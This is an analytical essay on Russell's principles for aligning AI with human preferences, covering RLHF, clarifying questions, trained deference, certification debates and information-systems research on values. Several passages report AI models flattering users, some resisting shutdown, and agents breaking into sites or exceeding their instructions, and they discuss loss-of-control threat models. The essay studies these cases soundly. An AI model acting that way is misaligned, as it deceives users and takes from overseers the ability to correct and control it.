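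Developers already face this problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with a reward learned from people's ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that the usual way of combining many raters' choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their place in each voter's ranking. With two options, this is majority voting. If most raters fail to notice that a remark is demeaning, the system may learn that it is harmless. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the people a remark would hurt, or letting copyright holders veto the copying of their work. A preferentist could accept the first suggestion, because the people affected know most about the harm, but would find a veto harder to accept, since it applies even when it lowers total preference satisfaction.

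### Principles people could share

Gabriel wants to align machines with principles that people could accept for their own different reasons, and he considers three ways of finding them. He does not think we should look for the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if somebody found it, reasonable people would still disagree, and programming it into machines would impose one group's beliefs on everyone else.

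Human rights already have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things, so they give a machine little guidance about what to do. Rights to food, education or health care would give more, but fewer people accept them. Published codes of AI ethics also agree less than they seem to. One survey of 84 documents found that they converged on principles such as fairness and transparency but differed over what these meant. Companies had written many of the documents, and Africa and South America were poorly represented.

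Gabriel's next method is the "veil of ignorance", devised by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Gabriel thinks they would want safe machines that remain under human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. But the veil does not always lead to one answer. Harsanyi used a similar device to defend adding up utilities. Someone with an equal chance of being Alice or Bob would expect, on average, 5 points from the playground and 4 from the lawn, so Harsanyi would choose the playground, while a person who gave priority to the worse-off would choose the lawn.

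The remaining method is to combine people's views directly, by adding up preferences or by voting and public discussion. Gabriel sees serious obstacles to adding up preferences, because an individual's preferences are often inconsistent and Arrow and others proved that every rule for combining rankings violates some condition that seems reasonable. Voting on general principles avoids having to combine everyone's preferences about every decision.

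Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour negotiating different standards for different kinds of system. They argue that no machine could calculate the best plan for all humanity, and that no company or government has an incentive to build one that serves everybody impartially. If people cannot agree on standards, they can each follow their own where their systems barely affect others. Where the effects on others are larger, a machine might follow the rules that people would have agreed to.

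A preferentist can reply that real negotiations favour the powerful and leave out people who are not in the room, such as the child in the mine and future generations. A sum of utilities at least counts everyone it includes. Working out what absent people would agree to also requires a good model of what they want, which is the problem Russell set out to solve. But before switching on his machine, people would also have to agree on how far it should favour its owner, whether envy counts and how to compare one person's utility with another's. The machine cannot learn the answers just by watching what people do.

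## Are today's AI systems built this way?

Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and AI agents, learn a great deal from what people write and do, but their developers do not train them as players in an assistance game. Russell's proposal is older than these models. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's look back at early work on assistance games, describes a plan people discussed at the time. Developers would collect a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use IRL to extract a reward function representing human values, and train a machine to maximise it. The plan had many problems, and assistance games were an attempt to solve some of them.

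Modern training resembles that plan in outline, because it also starts with text from the internet and ends with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. But no step tries to work out what the people who wrote that text wanted.

### From internet text to a chatbot

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI set it out for language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and it has four steps:

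1. A neural network learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It can then continue any document, but has no particular tendency to be helpful.
2. People write good answers to sample requests, and the network learns to imitate them.
3. The network produces several answers to the same request, and raters say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
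4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first network so that its answers get higher scores.

OpenAI used about 40 raters. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had only been through the first step.

The reward model usually assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. This is the noisily rational human of the off-switch game again, now choosing between two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time.

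In the last step, the developer looks for the model that maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(new model ‖ old model)

Here x is a request, y is the answer, and KL measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the original model's. λ sets the weight of the penalty for this drift. The penalty is there because the scores are reliable only for answers like those people rated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using one large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised against a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

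Developers also train models on written principles. In Anthropic's version, published in 2022 as *Constitutional AI*, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, then learns from the rewritten ones. Later an AI system, instead of a person, compares pairs of answers to train the reward model, though people still choose the principles.

Since about 2024, companies have added a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems and code that must pass tests. This training is an especially clear example of the standard model. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels recounts a podcast in which Russell traced this development. In Gardels's summary, models trained on such "verified rewards" pursue an objective relentlessly and do whatever is necessary to reach it.

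### How far does this follow the three principles?

Russell's first principle gives the machine no objective except satisfying human preferences. RLHF comes close to this because its reward comes from people's choices. But the model maximises a prediction of a rater's approval, and a rater can approve of an answer that is bad for the user. In an assistance game, the machine's payoff depends on what the human really wants, whether or not she notices getting it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this removes an incentive to deceive, since an assistant gains nothing by making its work look better than it is.

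OpenAI encountered this difference in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In November 2026, Russell repeated his general complaint that chatbots learn to please their users and may tell them what they want to hear even when it is false, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

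The gap is wider on the second principle, because a reward model normally gives each answer a single number. Suppose 73% of raters prefer a formal letter of complaint to a friendly one. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers formal letters, or about a quarter of people strongly dislike them. The formal letter gets the same one-point lead in both cases, and a model that maximises the score will write formal letters for everybody. A machine built on Russell's principles would treat the 73% as a starting estimate for this user, and would look for clues or ask.

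Some researchers keep track of the uncertainty during training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and optimised cautiously where the models disagreed, for example by using the lowest score. This reduced the damage from optimising too hard. Their method resembles that of the robot that planned for the worst when it met lava, but the finished model does not keep the set of competing rewards, which are used only during training.

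The third principle makes human behaviour the source of information about preferences. Language models have an advantage here that few people expected in 2016, because they learn from much of what people have written, which Russell counts as behaviour. A model trained on thousands of complaints about ruined holidays can predict much of what travellers dislike. But predicting what people write is a different task from satisfying their preferences. The part of training that determines how the model acts uses a much narrower record, mostly the choices of paid raters and the results of automatic checks. After releasing a model, the company normally stops adjusting the network until it trains the next version.

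### Learning and acting as one process

Shah and colleagues, including Russell, explained why this stop matters in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In reward learning, which includes RLHF, a machine first learns a reward from human feedback and then acts on it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so the machine can consider how its actions will affect what it learns.

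Their examples take place in a simulated kitchen. In one, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is too busy to say whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The robot should make the dough now, because every pie needs it, and leave the filling until she is free. A machine that had to finish learning before it started work would have to wait or guess. In another example, the robot asks how to dispose of a wormy apple only if it finds one. A machine that collects all its feedback beforehand has to ask about worms in advance or do without the answer. The robot can also learn from what the person does in the kitchen.

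The researchers showed that reward learning is a special case of assistance, in which the human only communicates and does all of it before the system acts. The general assistance problem takes more computation to solve, and they demonstrated the advantages of assistance only in simple environments.

AI assistants are no longer purely two-phase systems. If a user replies "shorter, and leave out the jokes", the next draft is shorter and has no jokes, although nobody has changed the network. Many assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations, so a user who mentions a nut allergy in March need not repeat it in June. In effect, the model uses what the user says as evidence to revise its estimate of what they want while it works for them, which is a substantial part of what Shah and colleagues asked for.

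Conversation alone doesn't give an assistant a reason to seek out evidence of what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a shorter version of a report, and there is a 60% chance that they want two pages and a 40% chance that they want a paragraph. The right version is worth 10 points to them and the wrong one nothing, and answering a question loses them 1 point. Guessing two pages is therefore worth 6 points on average, while asking first is worth 9. But a rater who sees only the next reply compares a finished two-page report with a question that has produced nothing yet. If the rater gives the report 6 and the question 3, training will teach the model to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that RLHF discourages a model from staying uncertain and asking for clarification.

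Developers could score the whole conversation by whether the user got what they wanted. A network trained on that score would have to learn to infer people's goals and ask about them, because both would raise its score. AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant, learned in roughly this way. So the obstacle seems to lie less in the language model than in how developers score it. However, judging whether a real user got what they wanted is much harder than checking the blocks of a house.

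### Do models ask when they should?

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues tested how well language models handle a request that arrives in pieces. They split complete instructions with known good answers into parts and had a simulated user reveal one part at a time. Over more than 200,000 conversations and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received everything at once. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but their results became far less consistent. They tended to fill gaps with assumptions, give a full answer too early and hold on to it when later messages contradicted it.

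In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and colleagues compared how speakers make sure they understand each other in records of human and chatbot conversations. The chatbots were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

Models may ask few questions because they fail to detect that information is missing, or because they cannot identify which question would help. *QuestBench* (2025), by Li, Kim and Wang, tests for these failures separately from the ability to solve the problem. Each of its problems lacks one fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school mathematics but picked the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning, even on problems they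 could solve when nothing was missing. On the planning problems, they seldom answered "not sure", although that was an option.

Much of the research on how accurately models estimate their own uncertainty is about facts rather than human preferences, but it still shows how training can work against Russell's second principle. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that, on average, 47% of the confident answers were wrong. They also examined the human ratings used in training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A reward model trained on such ratings will give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

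Most of these models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. But greater ability does not seem to be enough, since the ordinary reasoning models in the 2026 tests of REVOIR asked less the more they reasoned.

Changing the score helps. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi had models simulate the turns that would follow a reply, and judged the reply by where the conversation ended up. This produced a 5% improvement in a measure of how well the final answers matched what different users had meant, and the models also got slightly better at judging when no question was needed. *CollabLLM* (2025) applied a similar idea to writing, coding and mathematics. In a study of 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The reduction in time is the more informative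 result, since the usual worry about questions is that they waste people's time.

Asking questions matters most when a mistake would be permanent. The usual guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that a machine can recover from any error, so it can safely try everything. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) dropped that assumption and let the machine ask for help. They proved that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids catastrophe also earns a high reward, meaning that its average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. In theory, then, caution need not make a machine useless. But the result covers learning algorithms that can ask a helper, and we cannot infer from it how a language model will behave when it is about to delete somebody's files.

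### Deference as a rule

Developers now say that people should stay in control of AI. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, has set up a team to build systems that are "subordinate" and controllable. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if the only way to succeed is to get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

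Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also addresses this danger. One of the capabilities it tracks is loss of control, meaning a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has forbidden them to pursue self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own. That is nearly what Russell's first principle requires. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, above its other ethical aims if they conflict. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part, but it should not use deceit or sabotage to resist correction. The constitution also tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too freely, and to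 ask when they are really ambiguous.

Researchers who test whether models accept shutdown have found that most usually do and that some sometimes resist.

All these rules require the behaviour that Russell wants, but they produce it in a different way. For example, an employee might tell an agent to stop deleting files to clear space on a company's server. An agent trained to obey stops because training has rewarded stopping. An agent that defers out of uncertainty stops because the command is evidence that it was about to delete something valuable, and the same evidence gives it a reason to leave similar files alone on the next server. If it were already certain that the files were rubbish, it might keep deleting them, whereas the obedient agent would still stop.

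Anthropic chose the rule deliberately. In its constitution, it asks Claude for a commitment to human oversight that does not depend on Claude's other values or its doubts about its own judgement. In the off-switch game, by contrast, those doubts are the machine's only reason to let itself be switched off. Anthropic's approach is a reasonable response to Yudkowsky's worry about a machine that has nothing left to learn. It also resembles Carey's advice, except that Carey wanted a small shutdown mechanism that engineers could verify separately. A trained commitment is spread through the same network as everything else the model has learned, and nobody can yet inspect it in that way.

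The weak point of trained deference is that it may not carry over to new situations. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls an input dangerous if an AI system that went rogue in response to it could succeed. His plan begins by making sure that a system follows instructions on safe inputs. The hard part is getting the same behaviour on dangerous inputs, where developers cannot safely learn by trial and error. Deference that comes from uncertainty should in principle carry over more easily, because the machine works out in each situation why it should wait. In practice, the machine would need sound beliefs about its own fallibility, and developers using today's methods would have to train those in as well.

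The two kinds of deference could support each other. A model might obey a stop command without exception and still treat it as evidence about what people want. Russell's advice in November 2026 partly combines the two. According to the Daily Baltic, he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals and, where they lack information, put humanity's interests before the individual user's. The second recommendation is a priority rule that does not follow from the mathematics of uncertainty.

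### Russell on the industry

Russell thinks the companies are heading for what he calls a "loss-of-control transition", after which AI systems will be capable enough to achieve their objectives whether or not people share them. In the podcast that Gardels recounts, he described an earlier and less visible threshold, when the time left before that transition becomes less than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to believe we have already passed it.

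In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and in October Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) cites the two companies' agents as evidence that Russell's warning is right. The incidents fit his account of a machine that pursues a fixed objective past the limits people assumed it would respect, but they do not show that a machine uncertain about its objective would have done better. Nobody has built one of comparable ability.

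Russell attributes the companies' conduct to competition. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports his view that the head of every leading AI company wants to disarm but cannot do so alone, because investors would remove anyone who tried. Russell therefore accuses governments of "a total dereliction of duty". He has also said that people inside the companies admit they are not really working on the control problem. That is too strong as a description of the whole industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says his company has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and reducing the risks, and developers produce much of the published research on how models go wrong. Russell's claim that the race leaves too little time for this work is more defensible.

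OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can sometimes hold back. Russell told The Information that the decision was "about time". *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of honesty, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was also more inclined than earlier models to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited the company for the decision but argued that a private business should not be the one making it.

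### Should models need a certificate?

Russell would give the decision to governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and compared this to the safety car that slows a Formula 1 race without stopping it. Russell thinks the comparison is wrong because it makes safety depend on how much time the slowdown provides. He prefers the approach that governments take with new aircraft, and InternetUA reports that he would accept tests lasting more than a year. He noted, though, that Amodei also wants to require certification for models that reach certain levels of capability, which is close to Russell's own position.

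Russell says the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system should be about 1 in 100 million a year, whereas some company heads put the danger at one in ten or one in five. No trial period could show that the risk was that low, because a regulator who relied on observation alone would need about 300 million years of operation without a disaster, added up across all systems, to be 95% confident. The regulator would have to certify a system based on an understanding of why it is safe, much as engineers trust a wing partly because they know how metal bends.

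Nobody understands a large language model that well. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of an online discussion, reports that Russell compared the industry to an airline that breeds giant birds instead of building planes. In his comparison, the birds sometimes eat the passengers, and the breeders cannot guarantee anything because they don't know how birds work. According to the same summary, he suggests that training huge opaque networks may be the wrong way to build systems that need guarantees. A strict certificate could therefore keep the most capable models of this type off the market until researchers understood them or built something else.

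Opponents' arguments start from the same lack of knowledge. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* notes that developers with full access to their own models have failed to eliminate hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. It questions whether a government office could certify such a model as safe, and warns that a certificate could give people a false sense of security. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, also consider hard guarantees practically impossible. They have spent several years building a system of AI agents that values companies' shares. They propose regulating how people use AI and the consequences of that use, through a mix of legislation and monitoring by companies.

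Russell and these critics agree that nobody can now guarantee how a model will behave. He concludes that companies should not sell the most dangerous models, while the critics conclude that the law should not require a guarantee. Which conclusion is better depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Requiring proof in advance would be excessive for a system that might misvalue a share. But for a system that might escape human control, rules about use come too late if the harm is irreversible, and they rely on the user being in control.

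Other objections would remain even if the technical problem were solved. AEI notes that established companies can absorb the expense of approval more easily than start-ups can. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive but supports enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator. The Cato Institute predicts that the companies would capture the regulator and that politicians would use it to punish firms they disliked. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that models which can find and exploit software flaws are a legitimate concern but thinks approval before release is the wrong response. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers aircraft certification as one template for licensing AI in the United States, where a licence could be challenged under administrative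 law and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Ball and a co-author (2025) discuss regulating the large developers themselves instead of individual models or uses.

Russell's favourite comparison partly supports the critics. According to Stellar Moments, he blames the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, on a company that bypassed certification. The plane was certified, but the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing and did not know enough about the software that caused the crashes. The case supports strict, independent certification. It also shows that certification can fail when the manufacturer understands the product far better than the inspector does, and that gap is even wider with AI.

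A certificate before sale would also do little about models that anyone can download for free. Russell has warned that users can strip the safeguards from these models and use them to make biological weapons. He proposes building a lock into computer chips. He also wants companies to be liable for the harm they cause, so that insurers would press them to be careful.

American policy has been uneven. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for sharing models with federal evaluators and, as the Hoover Institution notes, explicitly said that this was not to be read as mandatory licensing. President Trump has dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as fake. Yet the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework that followed in August as voluntary only in name, and the Cato Institute says that the White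 House invoked its export powers after Anthropic decided to widen access to two of its models. A government that can delay a release without published criteria has some of the power Russell wants it to have, but lacks the tests he thinks should justify using it.

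## What had information systems research said about AI and human values?

Hospitals, banks and government offices have to decide how to use AI whether or not anyone certifies it, and information systems (IS) research studies such decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment Principles*, Han and Nikou (2021) reviewed what the leading IS journals had published about AI and human values. They concluded that IS researchers had contributed too little and had treated AI mostly as a technical and managerial subject.

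They searched three databases, Google Scholar, five journals that they call the top AI journals in the field, and the "basket of eight", the journals that IS researchers regard as their best. Articles had to be original studies in English, published between 2000 and 2020, that exactly matched search terms such as "artificial intelligence AND human value*", where the asterisk allows "values" as well as "value".

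The search produced 327 articles. Han and Nikou removed 302, including duplicates. They most often excluded an article because it mentioned AI but did not focus on its connection with human values, or because it was mainly about ethics. They read the remaining 25 in full and decided that none took their approach, which was to ask how people can keep AI in line with human values from its design through to its use.

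### Patents, card fraud and meeting schedulers

Most of the 25 articles dealt with technical problems. One used citations to classify patents, and another detected credit card fraud with a program modelled on the immune system. Han and Nikou describe only ten of the articles individually, and most of those concern people in some way. Elkins and colleagues found in 2013 that experts could feel threatened by software that assesses credibility, which made them less willing to use it. Marleen Huysman argued in 2020 that researchers should pay attention to the poor-quality work AI may create, as well as the jobs it may destroy. Other articles discussed online harassment, bias against minorities, how people and algorithms come to share a task, and the meanings of "value" when companies connect everyday objects to the internet.

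Two of the ten come closer to Russell's concerns than the overall verdict suggests. In 2003 Chanan Glezer, writing about software that schedules meetings between organisations, observed that such programs often interfere with people's ability to say how much control they want to keep. This is a modest, practical version of the question about deference. In 2017 Igor Aleksander wrote that machines could seriously threaten humanity if their algorithms served no broader values than "pragmatic efficiency". Russell similarly objects that a machine built on the standard model will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Han and Nikou may be right that nobody had studied alignment as they proposed to, but at least one author in these journals had noticed the problem.

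They suggested three directions for future work, which they called tentative and possibly naïve:

- Researchers should ask what human values are, drawing on several schools of philosophy. Han and Nikou borrow from Pär Ågerfalk the advice to study AI in its context, in communication and in practice.
- Researchers should find out which values are critical when people design and use AI. Here Han and Nikou cite Gabriel for the point that preferences may be necessary but not sufficient as a guide. They want colleagues to examine an AI system as information, as technology and as part of a social arrangement, and to study how these interact.
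- Researchers should work out which values come first for different groups of users, in different cultures and circumstances, and test how that ordering affects the way people behave towards the system.

Researchers studying triage software, for example, might ask what fairness means to the hospital's patients, whether fairness or speed matters more in an emergency ward, and whether nurses trust the software more after its designers act on those findings. IS researchers are well placed to do such studies because they already study particular systems in particular workplaces.

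### How much neglect does the count show?

The search terms were narrow. An article about whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly, or whether a scheduling system leaves nurses enough discretion, might not contain the words "human values". It might also refer to "machine learning" or "algorithms" instead of AI. Han and Nikou do not say whether they searched whole articles or only titles and abstracts, which could greatly affect which articles a search for "human values" finds.

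Leaving out ethics is a more serious limitation, because much of what anyone would write about AI and human values is ethics. Han and Nikou deliberately excluded it, explaining that the ethical side of alignment was significant but not their focus. They give only one total for all the exclusions, so readers cannot tell whether five of the 302 were about ethics or a hundred. If it was a hundred, these journals had published four times as many articles on the ethics of AI as the review kept in total.

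It is hard to check how they sorted the articles, because they lacked room to print the full list of 25 and do not name the five AI journals. The ten articles they describe all come from five journals in the basket of eight, and four of the ten are from the *Journal of Information Technology*. The selection was also looser than the stated rules. Huysman's article is a commentary and the one on online harassment introduces a journal's special section, so neither is an original study in the usual sense.

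The dates make the small number less surprising. Russell's essay calling for value alignment appeared in November 2014, so for almost 15 of the review's 21 years there was hardly any discussion under that name. *Human Compatible* came out less than 15 months before the period ended, and an academic journal can easily take longer than that to review and print an article. In 2019 the editors of a planned collection for *MIS Quarterly*, one of the eight journals reviewed, invited papers on managing AI, but research begun in response had little chance of appearing by the end of 2020. The review also counts only journals, so it would have missed a paper on AI and human values that Han and Nikou themselves wrote with two colleagues and presented at a European IS conference in June 2020.

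The review does suggest that value alignment had no established literature in these journals before 2021, since an article devoted to aligning AI with human values would probably have used those words, and the search found none. The broader claim, that IS researchers had contributed too little to the understanding of human values, would need evidence from the articles that Han and Nikou set aside. It would also need a comparison, but they do not say how many articles the journals published in all, or how many a similar search would find in computer science or philosophy. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, computer science has a related weakness, because its researchers often work on value alignment without specifying what they mean by human values.

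### A different third principle

Han and Nikou present Russell's three principles as the foundation of value alignment. They cite *Human Compatible* for the principles, but their wording is closer to *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a talk Russell gave two years before the book (Russell, 2017). In the talk, Russell used the terms "principle of altruism" and "law of humility", as Han and Nikou do. He also said "human values" where he wrote "human preferences" in the book.

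| Principle | Russell's talk | Russell's book | Han and Nikou |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The robot's only objective is to realise human values, meaning whatever people would prefer their lives to be like | The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences | AI's only objective is to realise human values, defined as in the talk |
| Second | The robot does not know what those values are | The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are | AI is initially uncertain what those values are, and may learn them by observing people |
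| Third | The robot learns mainly by observing human choices | Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences | People must learn to be better or, perhaps, simpler |

Russell himself had once used "values", so Han and Nikou did not introduce the word. But their third principle differs from his. Russell ended his talk by hoping that, as machines watch us to learn what we want, "we will learn to be better people". In his slides *AI: The Story So Far*, the third point is again about human behaviour, and "Will it make us better people?" appears on a list of open questions. Han and Nikou turned Russell's hope into a requirement and moved the observation of behaviour into the second principle.

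In their version, the machine still learns from people, but it no longer treats behaviour as conclusive evidence of what people want. They expect AI to learn certain essential goods, including safety, healthcare, food and shelter, and meaningful work, and they want designers to program it to put these first where necessary. Suppose an old man with a weak heart wants to keep climbing the hill behind his house. A machine built on Russell's principles would treat his climbs as evidence of how much he cares about the hill compared with his safety. If designers have already told the machine that safety comes first, it can only conclude from the climbs that he is behaving badly, because they have fixed that part of its objective, as in the standard model.

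Han and Nikou also make people responsible for something Russell left to the machine. They reason that because AI may learn from us, we need to behave well. Russell's machine is meant to work for people as they are, because it studies their motives without copying their faults. In the talk he imagined listeners who take food from the fridge in the middle of the night and do not want a robot to behave like them, and he said the robot might help them resist. Han and Nikou's warning is mistaken as an account of Russell, but it is quite reasonable advice about the data companies use to train language models, which begin by imitating text.

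The change from "preferences" to "values" affects what researchers think they have to find out. Russell explained that by "values" he meant whatever someone would prefer their life to be like, not "touchy-feely, goody-goody values". The post on Duck of Minerva had criticized this usage in 2017, because an objective value, such as a right, would hold regardless of what any agent preferred. Han and Nikou begin with Russell's definition, but their research directions treat values as something for philosophers to identify and designers to put in order. Those are sensible questions about objective values, but Russell's machine estimates each person's own preferences, so it does not need the answers in advance.

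Many writers on alignment use the two meanings interchangeably. Li (2026), in a research brief for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, describes a common assumption that preferences are values in concrete form, so that a machine aligned with preferences must also be aligned with values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference leaves out most of what a value means. A woman's choice of one nursing home over another does not show whether she was thinking of dignity, money or her sister's convenience.

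### Values that people feel

Han and Nikou had already begun work on the first of their research directions with Eugene Kelly, a philosopher at the New York Institute of Technology, and Eric-Oluf Svee of Stockholm University. In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence Alignment with Human Values* (2020), Han, Kelly and colleagues urged IS researchers to get ahead of public opinion on AI. As a starting point, they offered two theories from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that begins with careful description of how things appear in experience. The four developed the proposal in a journal article, *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values* (2022).

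The German philosopher Max Scheler developed one of the theories, that of "material values", around the time of the First World War. "Material" here means that values have content, not that they are physical goods. Immanuel Kant's ethics, in contrast, looked to the form of a rule, such as whether everyone could follow it. Scheler held that values are objective qualities and that we grasp them through feeling, roughly as we grasp colours through sight. For example, someone who watches a stranger comfort a lost child feels the kindness of the act without first consulting a rule or asking what they stand to gain.

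Scheler also thought that values have an order, with pleasant sensations at the bottom, then health and vitality, then beauty, justice and knowledge, and the holy at the top. He argued that we discover this order when we prefer one value to another, and that a preference can therefore be correct or mistaken. In Russell's theory, by contrast, a preference is simply a fact about a person, and people's preferences determine what the machine should aim for.

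Ranking values only by height seems to place a concert above a meal for someone who is starving. Nicolai Hartmann, who developed the theory after Scheler, answered that values differ in strength as well as height. The lower values are stronger, so violating them is worse. Killing someone is a graver wrong than failing to be generous, although being generous is nobler than merely not killing. Han and Nikou want machines to put goods such as food, shelter and healthcare first, and these are mostly strong values in Hartmann's sense but not especially high ones in Scheler's.

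The other theory is technological mediation, the idea that tools shape how people perceive the world and act in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, Don Ihde is its main representative and Peter-Paul Verbeek extended it to morality. *Living in the Flesh* gives the examples of the telescope, which led people to rethink their place in the cosmos, and ultrasound scanning, which changed ideas of what makes a good parent. Once a scan is available, expectant parents have to decide whether to have one and what to do about the result. In a passage quoted in *The Ethics of Supernumerary Robotic Limbs*, Verbeek writes that technologies play "an active, though not a final, role in morality".

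Han, Kelly and colleagues conclude from these theories that researchers can define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the "stable life tasks" that AI systems will perform. They add that technological mediation can help align designers and users with each other, and they propose a set of common principles on this basis. Restricting the project to particular tasks makes it much more manageable, because nobody has to list everything that matters in human life before building a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. The proposal resembles the later suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that each system should have standards suited to its social role. Both are difficult to apply to a general assistant, which has no single task.

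### Two ways to design a care system

Suppose a home-care service wants a system to support a woman of 83 who lives alone. Sensors can detect whether she has got up, eaten and taken her pills. The system schedules carers' visits and can send her daughter a message each morning saying that all is well.

A designer who follows Russell would start with two possibilities about what the woman wants from the visits. She may want company, or she may only want somebody to check her pills, which the sensors can do. The designer gives each possibility a probability of 50% and estimates that people who want company cancel one visit in ten, while people who only want the check cancel four in ten. If the woman cancels a visit, the probability that she wants company falls to 20%. If she cancels the next one too, it falls to about 6%.

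The system should still ask her before it ends the visits, because taking away her only regular company could do serious harm. She might be cancelling because she is ashamed of needing help. If lonely people who feel ashamed also cancel four visits in ten, her cancellations don't show whether she is one of them or only wants the check. A careful designer would include this possibility from the start, but only if they had thought of it.

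A designer who follows Han, Kelly and colleagues would begin with the values at stake in caring for someone. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) explores how designers might use theories of ethics to identify the values a product may affect. Here, those values might include safety, health, dignity and companionship. The designer might judge safety the most urgent value and companionship the higher one, and so set a minimum number of visits that the system may not replace with sensor readings.

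The designer would then ask how the system affects the people who use it. The daughter used to phone every morning to ask how her mother was, and now she finds out from a message. The carer may look at the screen before looking at the mother. *Can health technologies be “care optimizers”?* argues more generally that people often treat medical tools as neutral means to goals such as accuracy and efficiency, and overlook how the tools change what doctors and patients understand by care. The designer might replace the morning message with a suggestion that the daughter call, and watch what several families do with it.

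This second approach has an advantage here. The daughter's behaviour would give a preference-learning system little sign of a problem, because she chose to stop phoning and seems content with the message. Russell's first principle does cover the mother's disappointment, and a system that modelled it correctly would count it as a loss. But the system cannot allow for a change in the family's habits until somebody suspects that the message could cause one, and designers who follow the theory of mediation would look for such effects.

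The fixed minimum of visits is harder to defend. The woman may be cancelling because she likes being alone, but the system would still send a carer, based on a ranking she does not share. If the designer lets her opt out, her choice overrides the ranking, and the design is much closer to Russell's.

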